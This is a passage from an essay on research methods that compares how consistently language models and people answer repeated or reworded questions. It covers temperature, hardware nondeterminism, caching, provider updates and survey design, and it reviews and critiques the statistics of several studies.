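If a chat product's memory features are switched on, a new chat may open with notes from earlier ones, so starting one doesn't necessarily reset the model. Milička advises researchers to avoid chat products, send prompts through a provider's programming interface, and record the model version, temperature and exact time.

Even the programming interface can add text that the researcher doesn't see. Basta and colleagues sent identical messages to GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro and compared the token counts. Luna Pro had a fixed hidden preamble of about 1,425 tokens. A preamble doesn't undermine a retest as long as it stays the same, but the researcher can't tell whether it has changed.

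Products also vary for reasons that have little to do with the model. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 prompts that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, repeating each prompt 50 times for each of two countries. They did not log in, so personal memories played no part. Two answers to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time. These products search the web before answering, but ChatGPT answers differed even when they shared both the search query and the cited sites. The average similarity of those answers was 0.82, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. The researchers could not separate the model's own variation from the effects of web search, the routing of requests or experiments that the provider may have been running. The 32% therefore describes the variation users see, and would be a poor estimate of the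 model's own variation.

A provider can also change the model between two runs. Dutta and colleagues point out that hosted providers control revisions to the parameters and to the template that wraps each prompt. Retesting a model after an unannounced update is much like retesting a person who has changed their mind. The best protection available is to test a dated version, which many providers offer and which should stay fixed.

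Tschisgale and Wulff tested whether such a version behaves the same over time. They gave a dated version of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, always with the same prompt and a temperature of 1. They scored each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The average score was 0.632, with no trend over time. They then averaged the ten scores from each time point and used a Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into waves of different lengths, to look for rhythms. They found six prominent waves, from about nine hours to about seven days long. Together, these waves accounted for 20.3% of the variance and moved the score by up to 0.139, or 14% of the scale, between their highest and lowest points.

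None of the waves was exactly 24 hours long. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute this to a daily rhythm that changes over the week. Multiplying a rhythm of one cycle per day by one of 1/7 cycle per day produces waves of 1 + 1/7 and 1 − 1/7 cycles per day, which last 21 and 28 hours. The analysis found 21.0 and 30.9 hours, so the second fits less well. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect server load is the cause, because a busy provider may shorten prompts or send requests to a compressed version of the model.

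The 20% refers to averages of ten answers. Single answers varied far more, with a standard deviation of 0.260, or a variance of 0.0676. The published strengths of the six waves add up to a variance of about 0.0014, which is 2% of the variance of single answers.

The rhythms may also be weaker than reported. Even if nothing changed over time, chance would give averages of ten independent answers a variance of 0.0676 / 10, or about 0.0068. If 0.0014 is 20.3% of the total variance, the total is about 0.0069. That is barely more than chance would produce, whereas a real rhythm of this size should have raised the total to about 0.0080. The six waves passed a significance test, but a search across many wavelengths tends to turn up a few peaks even in pure noise. Repeating the study on a current model would be worthwhile before anyone relies on the 20% figure.

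If the rhythms are real, they matter most when researchers collect all of a model's answers in one short session. The researchers would miss the slower changes, and the model would look slightly more consistent than it is over a week.

### A setting with no human counterpart

People can be more erratic when they are tired or in a hurry, but nobody can turn a person's randomness up or down and leave their opinions alone. Temperature does roughly this to a model. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula for the probability of token i at temperature T, where y is the score that the model assigns to each token:

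pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

When a model has only two options, the odds at temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. If a model that answers in a single word favours yes by seven to three at temperature 1, the odds that it says yes at temperature 0.2 are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to one.

| Temperature | Share of yes answers | Pairwise agreement | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
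| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 52.2% | 47.8% |

At a temperature of 0.2 this model looks almost perfectly consistent, and at 1 it does little better than a coin toss, which would give a different answer 50% of the time, even though the model's parameters and the question are the same in every row. A low temperature also hides how strongly a model favors an answer. At 0, a model that gives yes a probability of 51% answers yes every time, and so does one that gives it 99%.

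A temperature of zero is usually the worst choice for comparing a model with people, because it suppresses the variation being compared. It makes sense only if the tool being studied runs at zero, as a firm's document checker might. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so it is arguably the best setting for measuring the model's leanings. But this discussion started with the complaint that chatbots change their answers in ordinary use, and the provider's default is the right setting for testing that, since it is what users get. It may also be the only practical one. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) used the defaults for eight frontier models because their interfaces offer no common temperature control.

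Researchers should choose the model's temperature before they see the human results. By adjusting it, they can in principle get any flip rate between 0% and 50% on a yes-or-no question, unless the model gives both answers equal probability. If they chose the temperature afterwards, they could make the model look steadier than people, less steady or just as steady.

### Different answers at temperature zero

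A model can produce different text from the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where the text ought to be the same every time. Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times each at this setting on eight sets of exam and reasoning questions. Accuracy on the same set differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. On college mathematics, GPT-4o reached the same final answer in all ten runs for only half the questions, and never produced the same text in all ten. Those models are old, but Basta and colleagues found in 2026 that the models they tested could still give different replies to the same conversation at temperature zero.

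The cause is that computers round intermediate results when they add numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an argument from the company Thinking Machines Lab that this effect of batch size is often the main cause. The computation may repeat exactly for a given batch, but a prompt is processed in a different batch each time. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work in which the number and type of chips and the precision of the arithmetic also changed models' outputs.

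Tiny rounding differences usually have no effect. But if the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can swap their order, and the rest of the text continues from a different token. Long answers give this more chances to happen, and Atil and colleagues found that models were less stable when they wrote more.

Engineers can make a model give the same output every time it receives the same input. Atil and colleagues did this with a small Llama model on their own hardware, without the usual methods for speeding it up. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software whose results don't depend on batch size and got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B, though *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this reduces throughput by about 61.5%. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why deterministic operation is still largely confined to debugging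 and verification.

Caches can let earlier requests affect later ones. To save work, a server stores its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes running the small model Qwen2.5-7B through 80 multi-step tasks at temperature zero, with one request at a time to rule out effects from batching. Without reuse, every token repeated exactly. With reuse, the model departed from the path it took without stored results in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when the researchers compressed its parameters to four bits.

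The cache passes on rounding errors but no information about earlier answers, so it is not memory in the ordinary sense. The percentages are also high partly because each task involves about ten requests, and one changed token can alter everything that follows. In a comparison with people, this hardware noise matters mainly at low temperatures and on near-ties, because random sampling causes far more variation at a temperature of 1.

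### How consistent current models are

Basta and colleagues screened 1,860 questions in law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics to find ones that their models answered consistently. Each model answered each question once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7, and they counted a question as unstable for a model unless all four answers agreed. Of the 1,777 questions with comparable answers, 18.2% were unstable for GPT-6 Luna and 14.1% for GPT-6 Luna Pro. The highest figure was 33.2%, for the small model Ministral 3 3B. These percentages combine answers from two temperatures, and requiring four answers to match finds more instability than comparing two.

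Some models are far steadier than this, even at a high temperature. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked four frontier models to choose between a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens, a made-up currency, and a gamble that paid 20 tokens half the time and nothing otherwise. The models faced each choice 50 times at a temperature of 1. The researchers used these choices to estimate the sure payment that a model treats as equal in value to the gamble. The standard deviation of this estimate was 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6 and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. Mikaelson and colleagues call Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but this must be a mistake, since a larger standard deviation means less stability.

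They think newer models are steadier because those models are more likely to calculate the gamble's average value. That value is 10 tokens, so a model that calculates it will take any sure payment above 10 and refuse any below it. If nearly every line of reasoning leads to the same answer, a high temperature changes the reasoning but rarely the answer.

Open-ended tasks are at the other extreme. Bagal and colleagues gave eight frontier models 100 pieces of customer feedback and asked each model three questions, ten times each, such as the top five reasons why customers had written in. They measured "theme churn", which is 0 if two runs list the same themes and 1 if they share none. Even the most consistent model that reliably gave usable answers changed much of its list from run to run. In a further test with 1,000 pieces of feedback, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.765, which is roughly the score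 when two five-theme lists share one theme. Some of this churn may be due to wording, because software decided whether two differently worded themes were the same.

A model's total score can stay the same across runs even when its answers change, for example if ten go from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports that accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points over five full runs of a test on Scrum, a method of organising software projects, but that range doesn't show how many answers changed. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) looks at individual problems. GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 solvable problems at one level of difficulty in every run, while GPT-6-Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs, even though the margins of error on their first-run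 scores overlapped.

A single figure can't represent how consistent AI models are in a comparison with people. Their consistency can be close to perfect when they can calculate the answer to a question but poor when they have to make a selection. People would have to answer the same questions before anyone could say which group is more consistent.

### Showing a model its own answer

Because a model can be reset, researchers can compare how the same model behaves with and without a memory of its first answer, which they can't do with people. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, did this mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They asked it 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities, at a temperature of 1. A second prompt then asked for a final answer. In half the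 conditions this prompt showed the model's first answer, and in the other half it showed "xx" instead.

The second prompt could also contain advice that Kumaran and colleagues had invented and attributed to another language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank, and came with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. Gemma answered every question once in each of the 36 combinations.

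| Advice | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% (inferred) | 0% |
| Same as first answer | near 0% | 0% |
| Opposite | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average of all conditions | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The best-known results, the averages of 32.5% and 13.1%, include the effect of contrary advice. The first row is more useful for comparison with an ordinary retest. Kumaran and colleagues give no exact figure in their main text for the hidden answer without advice, but the other figures allow an approximate calculation. Three times 32.5% is 97.5%, and subtracting 85.0% leaves 12.5% for the other two rows, one of which is close to zero. So Gemma changed its answer about 12% of the time when that answer was hidden, and never when it was visible.

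A human retest resembles the right-hand column to the extent that people remember their earlier answers, and a normal model retest resembles the left-hand column. Someone who mistook the first row for a comparison between a person and a machine would conclude that the person is perfectly consistent and the machine is not, although both columns come from the same model.

The design also avoids a weakness in the human studies. Schwarz and colleagues had to compare people who said they remembered their answer with people who said they didn't, and the first group may simply have had firmer opinions. Gemma answered the same questions in both conditions, so firmer opinions can't explain the difference. But the hidden condition isn't quite a full reset, because the model could still see the question and a note that "xx" had replaced its answer. Kumaran and colleagues accept that some of the changes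 in this condition may come from the altered prompt.

Seeing its first answer affected the model's confidence as well as its final choice. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the model's token probabilities and found that it rose by 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the first answer was visible. Without advice, the model's confidence was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden and about 0.21 too high when it was shown. A visible answer therefore shifts the distribution from which the model draws its next answer, so a thousand more draws in the same conversation would not recover the original distribution.

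To test whether the model was just copying its earlier answer, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own. This rules out blind copying, but the task was so easy that the model didn't need its earlier answer. It might still rely on that answer when a question is hard. Another experiment tested whether models generally give more weight to the prompt than to what they learned in training, by using invented cities and supplying all their latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed its answer much more often when its first answer was hidden (33.2%) than when it was shown (17.2%).

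One variation changed only the source of the first answer, which the prompt attributed to a different language model. The effect disappeared, and the model changed the answer in 31.3% of cases when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favours an answer because it is its own, and they compare this with people's wish to be consistent. The data fit that explanation, but the model could also have learned the habit from human writing, in which speakers mostly stand by what they have just said. The cause matters little here, because either way the model is more likely to repeat its own answer when it can see it.

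GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to stick to an earlier answer when they could see it than when it was hidden, though all these models are now old. The results don't show how large the effect would be in people, because a model sees its earlier answer word for word, whereas people forget, misremember and sometimes don't notice that they have heard the question before.

### When history makes answers less alike

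Remembering the conversation made many models less consistent in personality tests by Tosato and colleagues. They gave questionnaires to 23 open models one item at a time, either in a continuing conversation or with a fresh context for each item. The temperature was zero, so they varied the wording of the questions between runs to measure how much the answers changed. Keeping the conversation made answers to the same item much more variable from run to run in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, but less variable in the four larger ones.

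These results don't contradict those of Kumaran and colleagues, because the models had different histories. Gemma's history contained its earlier answer to the same question. In the personality tests, the history contained the model's answers to other questions, and these differed between runs. Suppose a change in wording leads a model to agree with the first item in one run and disagree in another. If each later answer leans towards the earlier ones, the two runs become less alike, and by the twentieth item they may look like two different personalities. The answers are then consistent within each run, but the answer to any one item varies between runs.

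*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly one answer predicts the next in conversations of this kind. On one set of potentially harmful requests, three open models refused 90% of the time if they had refused the previous request, and 33% of the time if they had not. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely similar patterns. The conversation history may not be the only cause of this pattern. The researchers had placed similar requests next to each other, and similar requests are likely to get the same response even from a model with no memory of the conversation. When they shuffled the topics, the link between consecutive answers weakened, which fits both explanations.

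The finding about large models is based on four models. A standard signed-rank test on four models cannot reach the significance that Tosato and colleagues report, so they must have counted individual questions as separate cases. Their correlation across all 23 models is better evidence, and it too suggests that history steadies larger models more. The most capable current models may therefore behave more like people in this respect. But anyone who gives a model a memory to make a comparison fairer would have to decide whether to include its answer to the same question, its answers to neighbouring questions, or both.

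## Different rewordings for people and for models

Most of the retests described so far kept each question's wording the same. But many complaints about inconsistent models are that they change their answers when someone swaps a word, misspells another or reverses the options. To find out whether people do this too, researchers would have to test them with the same changes, made in the same way, which they have rarely done.

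### Changes that only one side can notice

A model receives text as tokens, and two strings that look almost identical to a person can split into quite different tokens. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, mention this as a plausible reason why typing errors lower models' scores. They also list studies in which altering capitals, spaces or the symbols in front of the options changed scores. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, cite an experiment in which changing the end of a personality question, for example by adding a double space, had big effects on small models.

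Hardly anyone would notice a double space at the end of a question. Researchers who gave people both versions would in effect be asking the same question twice, so people's flip rate would be the same as for plain repetition. The model's sensitivity to the extra space can fairly be called a weakness that people lack, and it matters to a programmer whose software assembles prompts from pieces. But it would be misleading to average over a list of rewordings that includes such changes and conclude that people hold firmer opinions.

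People have weaknesses of their own. They can overlook an option at the bottom of a page, or prefer one because it is easier to reach with a thumb. The screen layout that Hernández‐Alava and Pudney suspected of shifting answers about pain has no equivalent for a model that gets the options as plain text. (A model that reads screenshots could at least be shown the same page.)

### Changes chosen because they upset models

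Researchers who study the robustness of models tend to collect changes that models handle badly, and often assume that people would handle them well. In 2023 Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models, some from the Llama 2 series and some from OpenAI, on survey questions. They made five kinds of change that, according to earlier research, bias people's answers, and three kinds, including typing errors, that supposedly don't affect them. The models often didn't show the human biases, and some models' answers shifted significantly in the opposite direction. Typing errors also changed the models' answers significantly.

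Tjuatja and colleagues gave the misspelt questions only to models and relied on earlier research for how people would respond. This weakens what looks like the clearest sign that models are more fragile than people. It is reasonable to assume that an ordinary slip in a familiar word wouldn't change people's answers, but this is less obvious for a misspelling in an answer option, where people might wonder what the option means.

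In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues showed that a similar assumption was wrong. People given irrelevant or misleading instructions reliably ignored the irrelevant ones and did the task well. Some researchers had earlier taken models' success with such instructions as a sign that models don't read instructions as people do.

### Synonyms that lose the meaning

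A rewording is a fair test of consistency only if it keeps the meaning, and whether it does can depend on the reader. Kostić and colleagues had a Llama model reword three sets of test questions in two separate ways, by replacing words with synonyms and by changing the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. They then tested 23 models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, the synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average and the changes in structure by 1.64. They conclude that models rely more on surface words than on abstract knowledge of language.

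One of their own examples makes this hard to accept as it stands. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", which the reworded version changes to "Ladder of necessities". Someone who has never studied psychology would find the two about equally informative. But "hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, so a psychology student who had learned the name would lose a useful clue. The wrong options lost technical terms too, with "Expectancy-value" becoming "Anticipation-benefit". The prompt instructed the Llama model to preserve technical terms, but the model evidently didn't always do so.

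No people took the reworded exam, so it is unknown how much of the 7.72 points comes from damage of this kind. Results for SQuAD, a test in which the answer is a phrase from a given passage, weakly suggest that some of it does. The Llama model had to leave the answer phrase unchanged when rewording SQuAD, and the share of exactly correct answers fell by only about 4 points on average. But SQuAD also differs from MMLU in other ways, since the passage supplies the information.

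The size of the drop also depends on the model's original accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B got 25.7% of the original MMLU questions right, about what guessing among four options would give, and lost only 0.9 points. GPT-5-mini started at 80.0% and lost 9.3 points, but that larger drop doesn't make it less robust than Llama in any useful sense.

Synonyms had the least effect in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which describes using a model to label data with several versions of a prompt that were supposed to be equivalent. Replacing words with synonyms moved the result by 3.23 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Turning verbs into nouns moved it by 16.50 points, and a version with restructured clauses differed from the others by between 8.38 and 28.10 points. The size of the effect therefore depends on the kind of rewording. If one study tests people with synonyms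 and another tests models with restructured clauses, the difference between the results may have nothing to do with people and models.

Researchers usually check for changes in meaning, though the checks vary. For *Brittlebench* (2026), three experts judged 35 pairs of questions for each combination of test and perturbation, deciding whether the original answer could still reliably answer the changed question. This is a sensible criterion for questions with a right answer. The experts also rated paraphrases from 1 to 5, as did a model, since checking everything by hand is expensive. The model's ratings were on average only 0.244 points from the experts' average, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.447. When most paraphrases are good, a judge can come close to the experts on nearly all of them and still be poor at picking out the few that changed the meaning.

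It is harder to tell whether two opinion questions mean the same thing. Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write and paraphrase questions about topics such as euthanasia. They read all the English paraphrases themselves and found that only three, across 657 controversial questions, changed the meaning. In one pair, the first question was whether it is "the government's responsibility" to offer undocumented immigrants a route to citizenship, and the second was whether the government "should" provide one. Somebody could well answer no to the first and yes to the second.

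For the German, Chinese and Japanese versions, Moore and colleagues asked fluent speakers whether all the paraphrases of a question meant the same thing. The speakers said yes in 69% of 562 judgements. Moore and colleagues stress that this is significantly better than chance, but in the other 31% a reader saw a difference somewhere in the set. A single odd paraphrase is enough for a no, so the share of individual paraphrases that seemed different is probably smaller. If a set contains five versions, and each of the last four has the same independent chance of matching the first, that chance is about 91%, since 0.91⁴ is roughly 0.69. Some readers were presumably careless, too. Still, if one reader in eleven sees a rewording as a different question, some of the flips it causes will be sensible answers to different questions.

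### More versions, bigger gaps

Researchers often report the gap between a model's best and worst scores over a set of rewordings. This gap grows with the number of rewordings, even if the model's sensitivity to rewording stays the same. Suppose that accuracy across rewordings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The difference between two rewordings then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, and its average size is 4.2 × √(2/π), or about 3.4 points.

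For larger numbers, it helps to ask when a given score lies between the worst version and the best. It does so unless all the versions score above it or all of them score below it. Adding up the chances for every possible score gives the expected gap for n versions:

expected gap = 3 × ∫ [1 − Φ(x)ⁿ − (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ] dx

Here x is a score's distance from the average in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the chance that a version scores below it.

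| Versions | Expected gap, best to worst | Expected drop, average to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 7.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 9.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 15.0 points | 7.5 points |

A model can easily take 100 versions of a test, while people would get bored, learn the answers or leave. If a study gave 100 versions to a model and two to people, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would be about 15 points for the model and 3.4 for the people, even if both were equally sensitive to wording. The standard deviation does not grow this way as versions are added, so it is a better figure to report, though an estimate from two versions will be very rough.

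The same thing happens when researchers call a question unstable if any rewording changes the answer. If each rewording independently has a 5% chance of changing it, 40% of questions will be unstable after ten rewordings and more than 99% after 100. A person who sees one rewording of each question would be unstable on 5%.

Searching for the worst rewording for only people or only the model distorts the comparison further. In a hypothetical example, people and a model are equally sensitive to rewording, but the effects of a rewording on each are unrelated. A researcher tries 100 rewordings on the model and gives people the one that lowers the model's accuracy most. On average, that version lowers the model's accuracy by 7.5 points but doesn't lower people's. If the effects had a correlation of 0.5, people would lose about 3.8 points and still look twice as robust. If the researcher had instead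 searched for the version people found hardest, the model would have looked more robust by the same margin.

The worst wording may also have scored low partly because of bad luck in that run. It would then do a little better if run again, so researchers who search for the worst wording should retest it before reporting the drop.

The worst case still matters, because a company whose chatbot serves a million customers will eventually encounter the worst wording and needs to know how the chatbot will respond. But a model's result on the worst of 100 wordings has to be compared with people's result on the worst of 100, and nobody is likely to measure the latter.

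### One version per person

People who see two versions of a question in one sitting may remember their first answer. Researchers usually avoid this by giving each version to a different, randomly chosen group. If the groups are large enough, researchers can attribute a difference between their answers to the wording. This method removes the effect of memory, but it doesn't show how any individual would have answered the other version.

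Suppose 60% of one group say yes to version A, and 50% of another group say yes to version B. It is tempting to conclude that one person in ten changed their answer. To see what the figures really allow, let a be the share of people who would say yes to both versions. The other shares follow from it:

| | Yes to B | No to B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to A | a | 0.6 − a |
| No to A | 0.5 − a | a − 0.1 |

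The people who flip are those in the top right and bottom left, so the flip rate is (0.6 − a) + (0.5 − a), or 1.1 − 2a. No share can be negative, so a must be between 0.1 and 0.5, and the flip rate can be anything from 10% to 90%.

At one extreme, a tenth of people switch from yes to no and everyone else keeps their answer. At the other, half of them switch from yes to no, 40% switch from no to yes, and only 10% stay put. Both produce exactly the same survey results. In general, if the two shares of yes answers are p and q, the limits are:

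|p − q| ≤ flip rate ≤ the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

The range of possible flip rates is narrow only when nearly everyone gives the same answer to at least one version. For example, if 97% say yes to one version and 50% to the other, the flip rate must lie between 47% and 53%.

With a model there is no need for limits, because each run in a fresh context is independent of the others. If a model says yes to version A in 60% of runs and to version B in 50%, two answers to the different versions disagree with a probability of:

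0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50

So the model flips 50% of the time, while the flip rate among people is somewhere between 10% and 90%. Comparing the model's 50% with the 10-point change in the survey would suggest that people are five times as steady, but the data don't support that conclusion.

The 50% flip rate is also a poor measure of the rewording's effect. Asking version A twice gives different answers 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, and asking version B twice does so 50% of the time, so nearly all the flips would have happened without any rewording. When runs are independent, the flip rate between two versions exceeds the average flip rate for repeating each of them by (p − q)², where p and q are the chances of a given answer under each version. Here, the rewording moved the model's leaning by 10 points but added only 0.1², or one percentage point, to the flip rate.

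The group figures don't show how often people change their answer when asked the same question in the same words, either. If 60% of a population says yes in each of two surveys, anywhere from 0% to 80% of people may have changed their answer.

A study that gives each wording to a separate group of people can therefore support a comparison of shifts. If the share of people who say yes falls by 10 points, and so does the share of the model's runs that say yes, the two have responded alike in that respect, although one share is measured across people and the other across runs. The same goes for averages on a rating scale. A comparison of flip rates needs people who each answered both versions. It also needs the flip rate when a single version is repeated after the same delay. Without this baseline, a high flip rate could mean that the rewording mattered or just that the answerer was unsure.

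### When the answer ought to change

All of this treats a change of answer as a fault, but a good answerer should respond when a small edit changes the meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They altered a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 short moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies. They then randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the originals or the edited versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions ten times.

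| Scenario and edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him → "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair "cross" → "into" a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

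Averaged over the 30 scenarios, the human ratings changed by 2.20 points and those of GPT-4o-mini by 0.42. (Schröder and colleagues call this model "GPT-4" in places, but it was a smaller and cheaper one.) GPT-3.5's ratings changed by 0.75 points, Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18, and those of Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on data from psychological experiments, by 1.25. A test that counts every change as an inconsistency would have ranked GPT-4o-mini as the most consistent and people as the least, even though GPT-4o-mini gave the release of rightfully convicted prisoners almost the highest possible rating.

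This is a sound use of separate groups because it compares one average rating with another. If a group's average moves by 2.20 points, its members must have moved by at least that much on average, and by more if some moved in opposite directions.

Schröder and colleagues attribute the result to models responding to similar text rather than similar meaning. Another possibility is that a model treats "shave" as a typo for "shame" and corrects it. The instructions said that surprising words were not errors, but a model may have been trained on so much misspelt text that it corrects them anyway. If so, the tendency that keeps its answers consistent when questions contain typos also causes its error here.

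People may also have missed some of the edits. Their average rating for helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection was still positive (1.76), and the ratings varied far more than those for the original (a standard deviation of 2.67, against 1.01). Some participants presumably read "into" as "across", or imagined a harmless reason for the action. The human ratings are therefore a standard for how people respond, which is not always how they should.

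The evidence is strongest for the two OpenAI models. People's ratings of the original and edited scenarios had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.89 for GPT-3.5. The correlations were 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for Centaur, and their difference from people was no longer significant after Schröder and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. However, a separate analysis found that these two models responded differently from people. All four models are old, and a current model that reasons before it answers would probably notice most of the edits.

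The result also shows why a flip rate alone is not enough. An answerer that says yes to everything has a flip rate of 0% under any perturbation. A good test would include both edits that keep the meaning and edits that change it, and check whether the answers change when the meaning changes and stay the same when it doesn't.

### The same rewordings for both

Researchers can give people and models identical material. In *Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant tested people and five families of models on the same seven kinds of difficult sentence, including garden-path sentences, whose opening words lead the reader to a wrong interpretation. They studied comprehension rather than consistency, but the same approach works for rewordings.

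Moore and colleagues compared the consistency of opinions expressed by people and by models. They recruited people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks. Of these, 81 answered questions about controversial American topics, and each person saw all the paraphrases of a question. Another 84 answered different questions about the same topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. Large models (at least 34 billion parameters) were at least as consistent as these people, both across paraphrases and within topics. On a measure of inconsistency that runs from 0 to about 0.46, people averaged 0.29 within topics and Llama 3 averaged 0.19.

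The comparison within topics is weak evidence about rewording, because someone can coherently think that euthanasia is wrong and should be legal. The comparison across paraphrases is more relevant, and its main strength is that it measures what individuals do. But the same people saw every version in a survey that typically took them two and a half minutes, so many of them must have remembered their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are. The scoring, however, probably made them look less consistent than they are, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge, because people could only answer yes or no, whereas the models' scores came from the probabilities of the options. The gap between people and models did shrink when they used a measure based only on the top answer.

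No participant in the study answered the same wording twice, so some of people's changed answers may have been slips or wavering unrelated to the paraphrases. The models answered each prompt once at a temperature of zero, which keeps most such wavering out of their results. This makes it hard to tell whether rewording itself affected people or models more. Still, the study undermines the assumption that rewording changes models' opinions but not people's.

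In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people the typing errors that Tjuatja and colleagues had tried only on models. They used two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion it expresses. For each task they wrote a basic set of instructions and nine variants. Ten people labelled each text under each version, and five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters labelled it 100 times. Each person saw only one version per task, so the study can't show how many individuals would have changed their answers.

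For each variant, they measured the distance between the labels it produced and those produced by the basic instructions. A distance of 0 means the two sets of labels were identically distributed. The table shows the results for five of the variants, averaged over the five models. An asterisk marks cases where people's labels changed significantly.

| Change to the instructions | Offensiveness: models | Offensiveness: people | Emotion: models | Emotion: people |
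|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different conjunction | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Request to be careful | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.34* |
| Typing errors in the labels | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.34* |
| New order of labels | 0.27 | 0.32* | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Different set of labels | 0.47 | 0.35* | 0.42 | 0.44* |

It makes more sense to compare the rows within each column than to compare people with models in the same row. People look less consistent than models in most rows, but even a trivial change of conjunction produced a distance of more than 0.3 among people, mainly because two groups of ten will differ a good deal by chance. Li and colleagues point this out, and note that the larger number of answers gives the models an advantage. Within the columns, the models' distances ranged from almost nothing for the conjunction to more than 0.4 for new labels, while people's mostly stayed close to their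 starting level. Li and colleagues conclude that some changes to instructions affect people, especially different labels, but that people are less sensitive than models to typing errors and to the order of the labels.

In the emotion task, the misspelt labels changed people's answers significantly, which contradicted the assumption that people simply read past typing errors. This was one of the first direct tests of that assumption. The misspelt labels made no significant difference in the offensiveness task, but with ten people per text, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. The significance tests also treated the 20 texts that each person labelled as independent, which may make some of the effects look more certain than they are. About one of the 18 tests would come out significant by chance, but eight did.

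The choice of variants matters here too. Li and colleagues first tried several dozen on the models. For the human study, they picked six that had caused the largest, middling or smallest changes in the models' answers, and added three others of different kinds. This is much better than picking only the worst variants, but the choice of typing errors was still lopsided. In both tasks, the misspelling shown to people had changed every one of the five models' answers at least as much as any other misspelling had. People never saw misspellings in the task description, which hardly affected the models. The result therefore shows only that the typing errors that affected models most also affected people in one of the two tasks. Li and colleagues did not look for the typing errors that affect people most.

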